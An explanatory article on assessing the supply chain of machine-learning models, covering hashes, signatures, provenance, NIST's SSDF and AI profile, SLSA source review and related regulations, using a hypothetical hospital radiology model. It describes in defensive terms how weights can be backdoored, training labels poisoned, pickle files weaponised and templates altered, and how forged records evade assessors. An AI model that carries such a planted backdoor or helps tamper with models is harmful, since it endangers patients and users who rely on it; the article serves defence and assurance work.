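# Assessing the software supply chain of machine-learning models: secure development, code review and tamper evidence

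## What does a supply chain assessment of a model examine?

A supply chain assessment of a machine-learning model examines whether the developers worked securely, whether the parts of the model came from the sources they name, and whether anyone changed anything between development and delivery to users. The assessor may be a buyer, an auditor or a team inside the developer's company.

Supply chain assessment comes from ordinary software, where almost every program contains parts that other people wrote. An attacker who alters one shared part reaches everyone who installs it. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 attack in which intruders planted code in the update process of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and gained a way into thousands of companies and the US government.

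Models have this problem too, and it is worse for them because a model consists of weights as well as code. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model's output comes close to the example answers in the training data. They largely determine what the model does, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

### From a base model to a hospital

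A hypothetical hospital buys a model that reads radiology reports and flags the ones a doctor should see the same day. The vendor is a small company that could not afford to train a model from scratch, so it started from an open base model. A large laboratory had trained this general-purpose language model and uploaded it to a hub, a website such as Hugging Face where developers store and share models.

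An attacker could have tampered with the model at the laboratory that supplies the weights or on the hub that supplies the copy. Someone inside the laboratory might have planted a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only on a chosen trigger. Someone with a stolen password might have replaced the file on the hub. Or the vendor might have obtained a look-alike that a stranger uploaded under a nearly identical name. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that a bad base model threatens every model that developers derive from it. A malicious file can also do harm before anyone uses the model, because some file formats, including Python's pickle, can hold instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file.

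Assessors next examine the data. The vendor fine-tunes the base model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialized set, here tens of thousands of old radiology reports. Partner clinics supply the reports, and a contractor's staff label each one urgent or routine. Anyone who handles the reports along the way can add records or change labels. If one labeler marks every report that mentions a particular brand of implant as routine, the model may well learn to do the same, and the hospital will see the error only when such a report arrives.

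The fine-tuning runs on open-source libraries maintained by volunteers and companies, from a script written by the vendor's engineers, on machines the vendor rents. This part of the supply chain gives an attacker the largest number of ways in. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects of the kind that AI systems use in production. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing the further dependencies of those led to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A small vendor will use only part of this code and will have read almost none of what it uses. An attacker could alter one of the packages, slip a change into the training script, or take over a rented machine and overwrite the weights directly. Training is also less orderly than an ordinary software build. Chaudhuri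 and colleagues say that it is often a series of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, with libraries that let engineers feed new data or code into a running job.

The vendor then quantizes the model, storing its weights at lower precision, say 4 bits each instead of 16, so that it fits on the hospital's own server. This produces a file with different bytes, and whoever controls the conversion could ship something other than a faithful copy. Here the vendor converts the model itself, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a third party usually converts openly shared models that people run on their own machines. The original developer's signature covers only the weights before conversion.

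The last stage to examine is delivery. The hospital downloads a bundle from the vendor's server. The bundle contains the quantized weights and several small files that hold settings and a template, which is the fixed text that wraps each report before the model receives it. An intruder on the server could swap the weights, but changing one sentence of the template may be easier. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign only some of the files, such as the weights, and leave templates and metadata open to later changes. The attack in that paper fails if the developer signs the entire bundle and the user verifies it when the model runs.

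Readers who know software security will recognize most of this. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues) adapts a standard diagram of eight threats to open-source software, from an unauthorized change in the source to a compromised distribution site. It changes little but the labels, replacing "build" with "train" and "package" with "model". SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification that grades evidence about source code and builds. Its current version, 1.2, lists another threat before these, a producer that deliberately supplies malicious software. In the hospital's case, the producer would be the vendor.

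### Hashes, signatures, attestations and provenance

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whatever the file's size. The hash of `hello` begins `2cf24dba5fb0a30e`. Capitalizing the first letter changes only one byte, but the new hash begins `185f8db32271fe25`, and the two hashes don't show how small the change was. Changing one byte of a model file of several gigabytes also changes its hash, so the hospital can calculate the hash of the file it received and compare it with the one on the vendor's website to check whether the bytes are the same.

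An intruder who can replace a model file on the vendor's website can probably replace the hash published next to it too. A digital signature solves this problem. The vendor uses a secret key to compute a value from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. The intruder doesn't have the secret key, so they cannot sign the altered file in the vendor's name.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed exactly these bytes. In 2025, Google released version 1.0 of a model signing library with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Google claims that signing lets users trust a model, provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an intruder changed the weights before the vendor signed them, the signature covers the altered weights and still verifies.

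An attestation adds a statement to the signature. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines it as an authenticated statement about one or more software artifacts. An artifact is any fixed piece of data in the chain, such as a dataset or a model file. A signature alone on the hospital's file doesn't show what the vendor meant by signing it, but an attestation can record which version of the conversion tool produced the file, on what date and from which weights, with hashes identifying both the file and the weights.

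Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from, which process made it and from what inputs. The hospital would trace it backwards from the delivered file, which points to a conversion record containing the hash of the fine-tuned weights. Those weights point to a training record, with the hashes of the base model and the dataset and the exact revision of the script. The base model points to the laboratory's own signature. If a record is missing, the hospital has only the vendor's word for everything further back. A bill of materials, the machine-readable list of components, covers less because it leaves out the process. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider provenance useful for protection only if a trusted build system generates it in isolation at the moment it makes the artifact, and signs it, which would rule out a spreadsheet that an engineer fills in a month later.

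All of these tools are tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-proof. Anyone with a copy of a model can still alter it, but a check can reveal the change. Writers in the field use the two terms loosely, and Chaudhuri and colleagues apply both to signed provenance. Evidence of tampering helps only users who look for it, so a vendor's signature doesn't protect a hospital that never verifies it. Google therefore recommends verifying the signature when a model is uploaded to a hub, when a developer selects it for an application, and when it becomes the starting point of another training run.

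### Why ordinary software assurance carries over only in part

To assure ordinary software, reviewers read the source code, and evidence about the build then shows that the program on the customer's machine came from that code. SLSA makes this a principle, trusting code rather than individuals because code is "static and analyzable".

Build evidence can trace a model to its inputs, as it can for conventional software, but reading a model's inputs is not enough to determine what the model will do. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts and templates, whose behavior a person can infer from their contents, from trained artifacts, such as weights, whose behavior no one can infer by inspection alone. Data doesn't fit neatly into either category. A reviewer can read any record in a dataset, but the records act partly as code because they shape what the finished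 model does.

If an engineer at the vendor adds a line to the program that marks every report mentioning a certain implant as routine, a colleague who reviews the change will probably catch it. But if the same rule enters through a few hundred wrong labels, code review will not reveal it, because the script has not changed. The wrong labels are mixed in with tens of thousands of others, and Chaudhuri and colleagues think that confident human review of training data after every transformation may be infeasible. After training, the rule exists only as a pattern across the model's many weights.

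*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST Special Publication 800-218A) extends the US standards institute's catalog of secure development practices to AI. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) write in it that secure engineering practices for versioning, lineage and reproducibility can be applied to the source code that defines a model's architecture. They see limits to tracking all the collection, processing and training behind the final weights, which exist only after training and fine-tuning. They advise applying the practices in full where possible and as far as possible elsewhere, and documenting the parts that the practices do not cover. The hospital can ask the vendor for a list of these parts, and a vendor that has never drawn one up has probably not thought about where its controls stop.

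### Secure work, an authentic file, safe behavior

Each of three claims about a model can be true while the others are false: that the developer worked securely, that the artifact is authentic, and that the model behaves safely. Sales material tends to treat them as one claim. A vendor might review every change, guard its keys and deliver the intended file, yet the model might still miss urgent findings in children because the training set held few reports about children. A vendor that skips review and shares passwords might, by luck, deliver a genuine file that works well. Or a vendor might do everything right and an intruder might still swap the file on the download server.

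A supply chain assessment examines whether a model was developed securely and is authentic. It does not establish that the model behaves safely. Booth and colleagues limit their guidance to cybersecurity risk, SLSA does not cover code quality or deliberately malicious producers, and Chaudhuri and colleagues leave the quality of a model's behavior to other papers. The hospital would need clinical testing to determine whether its model flags the right reports.

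A test result applies to the file the testers used. If the vendor had its model tested in March and delivered a requantized version in May, the March results may not hold for the new file. The hospital would notice the change by comparing the two files' hashes.

### Ranking the evidence

Assessors meet evidence of very unequal strength, and a useful way to grade it is to assume that the producer is dishonest and ask what a successful lie would take. Most vendors are presumably honest. But an honest vendor's evidence and a dishonest vendor's evidence can look alike on paper, and the ranking shows how much of the assessor's confidence comes from trust in the vendor. From weakest to strongest:

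| Evidence | In the hospital's case | What a dishonest vendor would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The vendor states that two engineers approve every code change | Write a false sentence |
| Internal document | Training logs, review records, lists of datasets | Forge records that agree with one another |
| Platform's signed statement | The cloud service that ran the fine-tuning signs a record of inputs and output | Break into the service, collude with its operator, or feed it bad inputs |
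| Outsider's recomputation | A firm that the hospital picks repeats the quantization and compares hashes | Hide the fraud in the inputs, since the step itself leaves no room |

How much more trustworthy a platform's signed statement is than an internal document depends on who runs the platform. If the vendor operates its own training cluster and holds the signing key, it can sign any statement it wants, so the statement is little better as evidence than a log file. If the platform is independent, users still have to trust it. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that an attacker who controls the attestation system, or the training environment it vouches for, can obtain valid provenance for a poisoned model. SLSA acknowledges that users will always have to trust some platforms, and recommends keeping them few and examining them closely.

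Recomputation, or re-derivation, ranks highest because an outsider can check the result without trusting the vendor. Liu and Tsai argue for it using quantized files. A dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file, so a signature cannot show that the file came faithfully from the original weights. An outsider can show this by repeating the conversion and getting the same hash. However, if the original weights were already malicious, an honest conversion carries the malicious behavior over and the hashes still match. Recomputation also needs a step that gives the same output every time. Training generally does not, because small numerical differences between runs accumulate, so repeating the vendor's fine-tuning would yield different weights even if nobody had cheated.

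For this reason, the ranking compares only evidence for the same claim, and a high grade on one claim does not carry over to another. Recomputing the quantization does not show whether two engineers approved the training script. The best available evidence for that may be a signed statement from the platform that hosts the code. The ranking also depends on the assumption that the vendor may be dishonest. A plain signature is enough to protect against an intruder who swaps files on an honest vendor's download server, provided the hospital already has the right public key.

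With a closed model, the assessor has to rely on lower-ranked evidence. If the vendor had built its product on a model it could reach only over the internet, neither the vendor nor the hospital would have a file to hash or inputs to recompute from. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how the provider of such a model can replace it without notice, leaving customers unable to go back to the earlier one. The assessor is left largely with the provider's declarations and whatever internal documents it agrees to show.

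Inspecting the file itself is separate from the ranking because it gives evidence about what the file contains, whereas everything in the table is evidence about where the file came from and how people made it. The hospital can scan the delivered file for executable code, or test the model on reports that might set off a backdoor. A dishonest vendor cannot forge this evidence in the way it could forge a log, because the hospital has the file. A clean result is weak evidence, since testers can try only a small fraction of possible inputs and a backdoor may respond only to one they never thought of. If a scan finds malicious code, that finding holds however good the paperwork is.

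## What do the standards ask developers to do and to prove?

A vendor's claim that it "follows secure development practices" means little to a hospital unless both know which practices the vendor means. Published standards list such practices, and the main one in the United States is NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF). Its project page sorts the practices into four groups: preparing the organization (PO), protecting the software (PS), producing well-secured software (PW) and responding to vulnerabilities (RV). Each practice contains numbered tasks, so PS.2.1 is the first task under the second practice in the PS group.

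The SSDF describes outcomes and leaves the method to the developer. Under PS.1.1, for example, a company can keep its code on a commercial hosting service or on a server in a locked room, provided that only authorized people and tools can access it. This flexibility lets companies of any size use the SSDF, but an assessor who is told that a company meets PS.1.1 still has to ask how it does so.

Version 1.1 of the framework came out in February 2022. NIST wrote it for software in general, and it has no separate tasks for protecting training data or weights. Booth and colleagues added them in the AI profile, SP 800-218A, which NIST published in July 2024 in response to a presidential order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST has kept the profile in its catalog. The profile covers the work from collecting data through training and evaluation to building the model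 into other software, but not running the finished system.

The profile has three audiences: companies that develop models, companies that build systems on them, and organizations that acquire those systems. The laboratory behind the base model belongs to the first group and the hospital to the third. The vendor belongs to the first two because it fine-tunes the model and packages it. Booth and colleagues suggest that the acquirer agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest to it. Without such an agreement, the vendor may assume the laboratory checked its training data, although the laboratory never promised to.

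### Thirteen tasks that bear on a model

The profile gives each task a suggested priority. High-priority tasks are critically important to the security of model development compared with other tasks. Medium-priority tasks directly support that security, and Low-priority tasks help but are generally no more important than most others. Under each task, the profile separates recommendations, which a developer should carry out, from considerations, which a developer should only think about doing. An assessor who misses this difference can fault a developer for skipping something optional.

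The table lists the tasks that matter most for a model and their priorities. The profile does not specify what evidence to collect, so the last column contains suggestions.

| Task | Priority | What the developer should do | What an assessor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.3.3 | Medium | Set up tools that leave records of secure practice | The raw records for one release, rather than a summary |
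| PO.5.1 | High | Separate and protect each environment, including the one for training | The access list for the training machines and the log of changes to stored models |
| PO.5.2 | Medium | Secure the computers that developers and testers use | Settings from a sample of those computers |
| PO.5.3 | High | Monitor the development environments continuously | A recent alert, with notes on what staff did about it |
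| PS.1.2 | High | Protect training and test data from unauthorized access and changes | The accounts that could write to the dataset, and the results of integrity checks |
| PS.1.3 | High | Protect weights and configuration settings in the same way | Hashes of the weights at the end of training and at release |
| PS.2.1 | Medium | Give customers the means to verify a release | A hash or signature for every file in the bundle |
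| PS.3.2 | Medium | Keep and share provenance for all components of each release | The provenance record for the delivered version |
| PW.3.1 | High | Analyze data for poisoning and tampering before using it | The report, with the hash of the dataset it covers |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Track where data came from and document what has no known origin | The list of data of unknown origin |
| PW.3.3 | Medium | Include adversarial samples, inputs made to mislead the model, in training and testing | The samples and the test results |
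| PW.7.1 | Medium | Decide whether people, tools or both will examine the code | The written policy |
| PW.7.2 | High | Carry out the examination and record every issue | Issue records for the training script, including those closed without a fix |

Most High-priority tasks keep intruders or bad data out. Most of the tasks that give an outsider something to check (PO.3.3, PS.2.1, PS.3.2 and PW.3.2) are Medium priority, and PS.3.1, archiving the files and supporting data of each release, is Low. A developer who works through the list by priority will secure its systems first and produce the evidence later, if at all. That order makes sense for the developer, but a buyer who wants the evidence should name the tasks that produce it in the contract.

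In PO.3.3, NIST uses "artifact" to mean a piece of evidence, and its example is an attestation about the integrity and provenance of a training dataset. In most writing on supply chains, the dataset itself would be the artifact.

### What the wording allows

Booth and colleagues recommend that developers store model weights apart from the training data, monitor them continuously for changes, and permit only indirect access, for example by letting engineers send requests to a service that runs the model instead of opening the file. They also suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights. For extra protection, they list encryption, digital signatures, machines with no network connection, and approval by several people, in proportion to the risk.

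An assessor can test part of PS.1.3 by comparing two hashes of the model weights. The training system should have recorded one when the last run finished, and the release system should have recorded the other when it released the file. If the hashes match, the weights did not change in between, provided nobody could have edited both records. If they differ, the developer should be able to name the step that explains the difference, such as quantization, and show who ran it.

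Under the looser wording of PS.2.1, developers should provide "cryptographic hashes or digital signatures" for a model and its components. A vendor that posts only an unsigned hash on its download page has met the recommendation, so the hospital should ask for a signature too. The hospital can check whether the vendor has followed PS.2.1 without the vendor's help, by looking for a hash or signature among the materials available to customers.

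Booth and colleagues accept that the provenance of data is not always known, and PW.3.2 asks developers to track it where they can and to document where they cannot. A vendor that claims to know the origin of every record in a large dataset is probably trusting its suppliers too much. The profile lists disclosing the provenance of training data to customers only as a consideration, so a closed developer can follow the profile without disclosing it.

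PW.3.1 would apply to the contractor's labeler who marks every report that mentions one brand of implant as routine. The vendor should analyze the labels before training, and the profile suggests methods such as anomaly detection. Comparing each labeler's share of urgent labels might not expose the problem if few reports mention the implant, but breaking the labels down by device would. The assessor should therefore ask which comparisons the vendor ran, because a result of "no anomalies found" may come from a search that could not have detected this problem.

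PW.7 is the practice buyers are most likely to misread. It calls for "code review and/or code analysis", where review means a person reads the code and analysis means tools search it, with or without a person's help. A vendor can therefore satisfy the wording by running an automated scanner, even if nobody reads the training script. Saying "we follow PW.7" is a much weaker claim than saying two engineers approve every change, which SLSA's source code levels address. PW.7.2 also recommends scanning all models for malware and backdoors. Malware scanning is fairly routine, but no scan can rule out a backdoor in the weights.

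The profile treats human-written and AI-generated code alike, on the assumption that developers should evaluate all source code before using it. The Center for Internet Security and SAFECode, an industry group for software assurance, also say that AI-generated code should go through the same testing, review and validation as code that people write, in a guide to assessing software security that they updated in July 2026 (CIS and SAFECode, 2026). Assessors then don't have to establish who or what wrote each line. But the rule doesn't address the volume of code, and a team whose tools produce several times as much needs a matching increase in review to keep its standard.

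The profile ranks some risks that matter for models lower than an assessor might expect. It mentions safer file formats only as a consideration under PW.6.1, a Low-priority task, despite the danger from formats such as pickle. The profile partly makes up for this with PW.4.4, a High-priority task to verify, scan and test any acquired model before use. The vendor should have done this for its base model, and the assessor can ask for the scan report and its date.

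### Following the profile without doing everything in it

Booth and colleagues describe the profile as a starting point, "not a checklist to follow". They expect organizations to adapt it and omit what does not apply, after weighing risk, cost and feasibility. This is sensible advice for a developer, since an eight-person company that fine-tunes one model doesn't need the controls of a large laboratory.

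SP 800-218A sets no pass mark, so two vendors can both say that they follow it when one performs nearly every task and the other performs a third of them. The assessor therefore needs each vendor's list of which tasks it performs, which it skips and why. The assessor can check a reason such as "we store no customer data in the training environment" against the facts. An unexplained "not applicable" usually means that nobody considered the task.

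The guide from CIS and SAFECode builds on the SSDF and links practices to the documents and records that development teams can use to demonstrate them. An assessor who starts from such a list spends less time arguing about what counts as proof. The guide covers software security in general, however, so assessors still have to take questions about weights and training data from the AI profile.

A claim to follow the SSDF should also name a version, because NIST is revising the framework. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft published in December 2025 in response to Executive Order 14306, and comments closed on January 30, 2026. The draft adds practices on continuous improvement (PO.6) and reliable updates (PS.4). NIST planned to finish the new version by March 31, but its project page, last updated on April 13, 2026, still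 listed version 1.1 as final. The same page listed the AI profile of July 2024 with no revision, so the profile still supplements version 1.1.

PS.4 would matter to anyone who buys a model. Under it, producers should test updates before delivering them and, preferably, let customers control when to accept them. With that control, the hospital could keep the version tested in March until somebody had tested the one delivered in May. Customers of a closed model would gain even more, because the developer can replace it without notice.

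### The rise and withdrawal of the US attestation form

For a few years, US policy made the SSDF a condition of selling software to federal agencies. President Biden's executive order of May 2021 began this process, some months after the SolarWinds attack came to light. In September 2022 the White House budget office directed the cybersecurity agency CISA to write a common form for producers to sign. CISA went through two drafts, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA finalizes secure software development self attestation form*, and published the final version in March 2024.

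The form was a self-attestation, meaning that the producer vouched for itself without an outside check. The producer declared that it developed its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, maintained provenance for its components, and checked for vulnerabilities with automated tools or something comparable. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. A producer could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside firm.

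The budget office withdrew the mandate on January 23, 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), memorandum M-26-05, rescinded the 2022 policy and its 2023 companion. Vought, the office's director, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also wrote that it kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own software and ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

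Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance policies that match their risks. They may keep using the form, and they may also write contracts that entitle them to a bill of materials on request. CISA has since finished the bill-of-materials guidance that the memorandum cites in draft, though Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports that it leaves AI-specific fields to separate guidance from the G7.

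The best argument for a common form is that it saves work on both sides. A producer with forty government customers answers one set of questions instead of forty, and the agencies can compare the answers. Requiring an executive's signature also helps, because an executive who knows that lying to a federal agency can be a crime has a reason to ask the engineers whether the statements are true. That conversation may improve security more than the form. A small agency with no security specialists also gets a minimum standard that it could not have written on its own.

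Critics can reply that a producer with excellent controls and one with barely adequate controls sign the same statements, so an agency can't tell them apart. The form required a signature but no supporting evidence. It also treated software that schedules meetings much like software that helps run a power plant, and Vought's argument about tailored requirements is hardest to answer on this point.

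His claim about cost is harder to judge because the memorandum contains no figures on what the form cost or whether it reduced attacks. "Unproven" is therefore fair, but it applies equally to the policy that replaced the form. If every agency now writes its own questionnaire, producers could end up with more paperwork than before. The outcome depends largely on how many agencies keep the old form as an option.

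The form never offered much assurance about models. CISA finished it four months before NIST published the AI profile, and the form's statements concern software in general. Because none of them dealt with weights specifically, a laboratory could probably have signed it in good faith even if dozens of employees could overwrite the weights. A buyer can still use the form as a minimum, but should add questions based on PS.1.2, PS.1.3 and PW.3.

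### What other instruments require, and what proof they accept

The SSDF profile tells developers to track provenance, but the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS, is more specific about what the record should contain. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) calls for a manifest of the training data that lists each source with its exact version and point of origin, along with hashes of the content, the amount of text and every transformation applied before training. The manifest should also cover the data for fine-tuning and validation.

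The manifest doesn't record the proportions in which training draws on each source. In the coalition's example, 80% of the text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who swapped the last two figures would alter what the model learns without changing any document, and every hash in the manifest would still match. The coalition therefore says that developers should also record the proportions cryptographically, so that later changes can be detected.

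The guidance also covers checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a training system saves along the way. It asks developers to sign each checkpoint and verify it before the next stage of training. If an insider edits a stored checkpoint, the check fails and training stops. This does not help if the insider can use the signing key, or if the change happens inside the training process before the system signs the checkpoint. The coalition also wants developers to pin each software dependency to a version with a known hash, because a compromised Python package could silently change the training data.

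The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI based its standard EN 304 223 on it. The code asks developers to keep an audit trail and to release hashes for the model components they share. Customers can use those hashes directly, and most of these instruments offer them less.

EU law sets more general duties. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter how they work, with measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components where appropriate. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices in general. It requires manufacturers to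 draw up a bill of materials, but the bill need only cover top-level dependencies and manufacturers don't have to publish it. AI software pulls in thousands of packages indirectly, so such a list could omit much of its code.

| Instrument | Force | What it requires | Proof it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF with the AI profile | Voluntary | Secure practice throughout development, including data and weights | Whatever buyer and supplier agree on |
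| US attestation form | Each agency's choice since January 2026 | Practices from the SSDF, for software in general | An executive's signature or an outside assessment |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Voluntary | Data manifests, fixed dependencies, signed checkpoints | Records that an outsider could audit |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | An audit trail and hashes for released components | The developer's documents and the hashes |
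| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, in phases | Resistance to tampering and poisoning | Technical documentation, with an outside body for some systems |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Law, with a voluntary code | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | Documentation for the EU's AI Office |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law, in phases | Secure design, handling of vulnerabilities, a bill of materials | The manufacturer's own assessment for most products |

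A legal requirement does not necessarily lead to better proof. The Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but it lets manufacturers assess most products themselves. Although the coalition's guidance is voluntary, a developer that followed it would hold signed checkpoints and hashed datasets that an outsider could test. An assessor should therefore look at what evidence a standard produces before giving much weight to whether the developer had to follow it.

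### From the company's practice to the delivered file

Conforming to any of these instruments shows how an organization worked over some period, but the hospital receives a single file. A producer could sign the US form once for the whole company, and the signature would cover products that its engineers had not yet started. Suppose the vendor signed in January, fine-tuned the model in March and delivered it in May. The form could be accurate without showing that the engineers followed the practices in March or that the delivered file came from that training run.

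Companies also make exceptions to their policies. An engineer who has to fix a fault before a Monday deadline may train on a personal machine over the weekend and copy the weights straight to the release server. The policy hasn't changed, and an auditor who examines ten other releases will find that they all followed it, even though the one the hospital runs did not.

The assessor can narrow this gap by starting from the file. The hospital calculates the hash of the weights it received and asks the vendor for the records that contain that hash or lead to it: the conversion record, the log of access to the weights, the analysis of the dataset and the review of the training script. The assessor can then ask how the vendor carried out PS.1.3, PW.3 and PW.7 for this model, rather than in general. If the vendor can produce only its policy for one of those tasks, the hospital has no evidence that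 the vendor followed the policy for this file.

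## How can an assessor tell that the code was reviewed?

The hospital has asked for the review records of the training script, and the vendor replies that two engineers approve every change. That is more than the SSDF's practice PW.7 requires, since an automated scan can satisfy it. The vendor's word is also weak evidence of what it actually does. Logs from the platform that hosts the code are more reliable, because they record each change as it arrives and the accounts that approved it. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source track, which grades this kind of evidence in four levels.

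### From version control to two-party review

Programmers keep code in a version control system, usually git, which stores a project as a series of revisions. Each revision is a snapshot of all the files, and git identifies it by a hash. A branch is a name that points to the newest revision in one line of work and moves forward when a new revision is added. Many teams release their software from a branch called `main`.

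SLSA's *Source* sets out what a developer and its hosting platform, such as GitHub, must do at each level. Level 1 requires little more than version control, so that people can refer to an exact revision. At Level 2, the platform preserves the history of each branch and issues a record of how each new revision was created. At Level 3, it also enforces rules that the developer has chosen, such as requiring changes to pass certain tests before they enter `main`. Level 4 also requires two trusted people to agree to every change in a protected branch, which is a branch where the platform enforces such rules.

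The history has to show every past state of the branch, when it changed and who changed it. The platform must also refuse any update that doesn't build on the current revision. Otherwise, Git allows a force push, which replaces part of the history with a different version. An engineer who could force-push to `main` could add a line to the vendor's training script on Friday, train the model over the weekend and remove the line from the history on Monday.

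SLSA makes one exception, which lets a developer erase content to meet legal or privacy requirements. The vendor would have to do this if, for example, someone committed a patient's report by mistake. The developer must document how it handles such removals, but it may keep the log of them private. An assessor should ask to see that log, because someone could use the same kind of erasure to hide a bad change. Removing a revision also changes the hash of every later one, so a hash in an old training record may no longer match any revision in the repository.

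The platform must create detailed records, called source provenance, at the time of each change. SLSA leaves their format to the platform, so an assessor who can read one platform's records may need help with another's. Most assessors will start with a shorter document.

### Checking the platform's summary

The shorter document is a source verification summary, a signed statement of the level that one revision meets. Before using it, an assessor lists the platforms it trusts, their public keys, and the highest level it will accept from each. In SLSA's example, a platform claims Level 3 but the assessor trusts it only to Level 2. That would be reasonable if the vendor hosted its code on its own server.

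The assessor then verifies the signature and compares six fields with the values it expects.

| Field | Expected value | What a mismatch reveals |
|---|---|---|
| `verifier.id` | The trusted platform | A summary from some other platform |
| `subject.digest` | The hash of the revision used for training | A summary of a different revision |
| `verificationResult` | `PASSED` | A revision that failed the developer's own rules |
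| `resourceUri` | The vendor's repository, where it stores the project | A copy from somebody else's repository |
| `sourceRefs` | The release branch | Code from an experimental branch |
| `verifiedLevels` | The promised level and any extra rules | A revision made without the promised controls |

A vendor that claims Level 4 may have trouble recording that level in the last field, because SLSA's listed values for that field stop at Level 3. The developer can add its own properties, with names that start with `ORG_SOURCE_`, and could use one to record two-party review. Because the developer defines these properties, the assessor needs the written definition as well as the name.

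SLSA requires that anyone authorized to access a revision be able to get its summary and provenance. This works well for open-source training code. The hospital has no access to the vendor's private repository, so SLSA doesn't entitle it to the summary either. It would have to write that right into the contract or send an auditor who can see the repository.

### A rule counts only while it stays on

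Suppose the vendor starts requiring two-party review on February 1, when `main` points to revision A. Under SLSA, the requirement applies from the next revision, B, and not to A or anything before it. If the vendor wrote most of its training script in 2024, that code may never have had a second reader, even though every change since February has had one. A full review of revision A would close this gap, and the assessor can ask whether anybody did one.

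Suppose that on March 3 an engineer turns off the code-review rule for an hour, pushes an urgent fix and turns the rule back on. Under SLSA, the rule's continuity must then restart from a new revision. This matters because the unreviewed fix is still in the training script when the vendor trains the model on March 10.

A screenshot of the platform's settings on March 10 would show that the review rule was in force that day, but not whether it was in force on March 3. SLSA advises assessors to generally prefer explicit attestations to inferences from a platform's configuration, because settings are hard to get right and keep right. The verification summary does not yet include how long a rule has been in force, although SLSA names this as a possible addition. The assessor should therefore ask at which revision each rule's current unbroken enforcement began, and ask for a list of earlier interruptions.

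### Who may approve a change

At SLSA Level 4, changes must be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. A trusted author counts as one of the two, so a change by a staff engineer needs one other approval, while a change from an outside contributor needs two.

Three further conditions stop people from getting around the rule. The approval has to cover the final revision, so an engineer can't get approval for a harmless change and then add to it. Approval also applies only to a particular repository and branch, so a data filter approved for an experiment needs another review before it moves into the production training code. Finally, the platform must clearly show reviewers what accepting the change would do.

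The wording lets an organization give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception, for example so that a bot that updates dependencies can merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. No single person should be able to influence the robot's identity or its code. An assessor should get the list of exceptions, since a bot with permission to update every package can bring in far more new code than any engineer writes.

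### Code that reviewers can read and files they can't

SLSA requires the platform to display readable comparisons, called diffs, between revisions of plain text. For other files, it only recommends a form people can understand, such as a rendered image or the provenance of a binary file. A diff of a training script shows the deleted and added lines side by side, but a diff of two weight files would show billions of changed numbers, if the platform displayed it at all.

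Teams often keep large files outside the repository and commit a short text pointer containing each file's hash. When somebody replaces the weights, the reviewer sees only that the hash changed. They can confirm that the new hash matches a training record, but they can't review the weights themselves. A dataset in a text format does produce a readable diff, but nobody will read 30,000 radiology reports line by line. Most weights and data therefore need checks other than two-party review.

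Code review can still cover all the code that shapes a model, not just the application code that the hospital's staff will use. It should include training scripts and configuration files, because a configuration can set which dataset to load and how often to repeat it. Data filters are just as important to review. If the vendor's filter drops reports shorter than 50 words as probable errors, it may drop short, urgent reports, and a radiologist who read that line of code would probably object.

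Some models also learn from a reward function, code that scores their answers during training so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. If this code rewards brevity slightly too much, the model can learn to leave out findings. Evaluation code also needs review, because a script that silently skips reports it can't parse will overstate the model's accuracy, and the hospital may rely on that figure.

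Code in notebooks is the most likely to escape review. Notebooks mix code, notes and results, and researchers run them one piece at a time, often out of order. The files are text but also store output and formatting, so a small edit can produce a long and confusing diff. Many notebooks never enter a protected branch. If the vendor cleaned its reports in a notebook on somebody's laptop, every revision of the official repository could meet Level 4 even though no second person had read the cleaning code. To catch this, the assessor can ask for the revision of the code that performed each step in the training record.

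The scripts that build and publish releases also need review, since whoever controls them can release a different file. They are easy to forget because they don't affect what the model learns.

### How far a sample goes

When the platform hasn't enforced two-party review, or has only recently started to, assessors often check a sample of changes. If 40 of a repository's 4,000 changes (1%) had no review, a random sample of 300 has a 92.5% chance of missing any particular one of them. The chance of missing all 40 is about 0.925^40, or 4%, so the assessor has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one.

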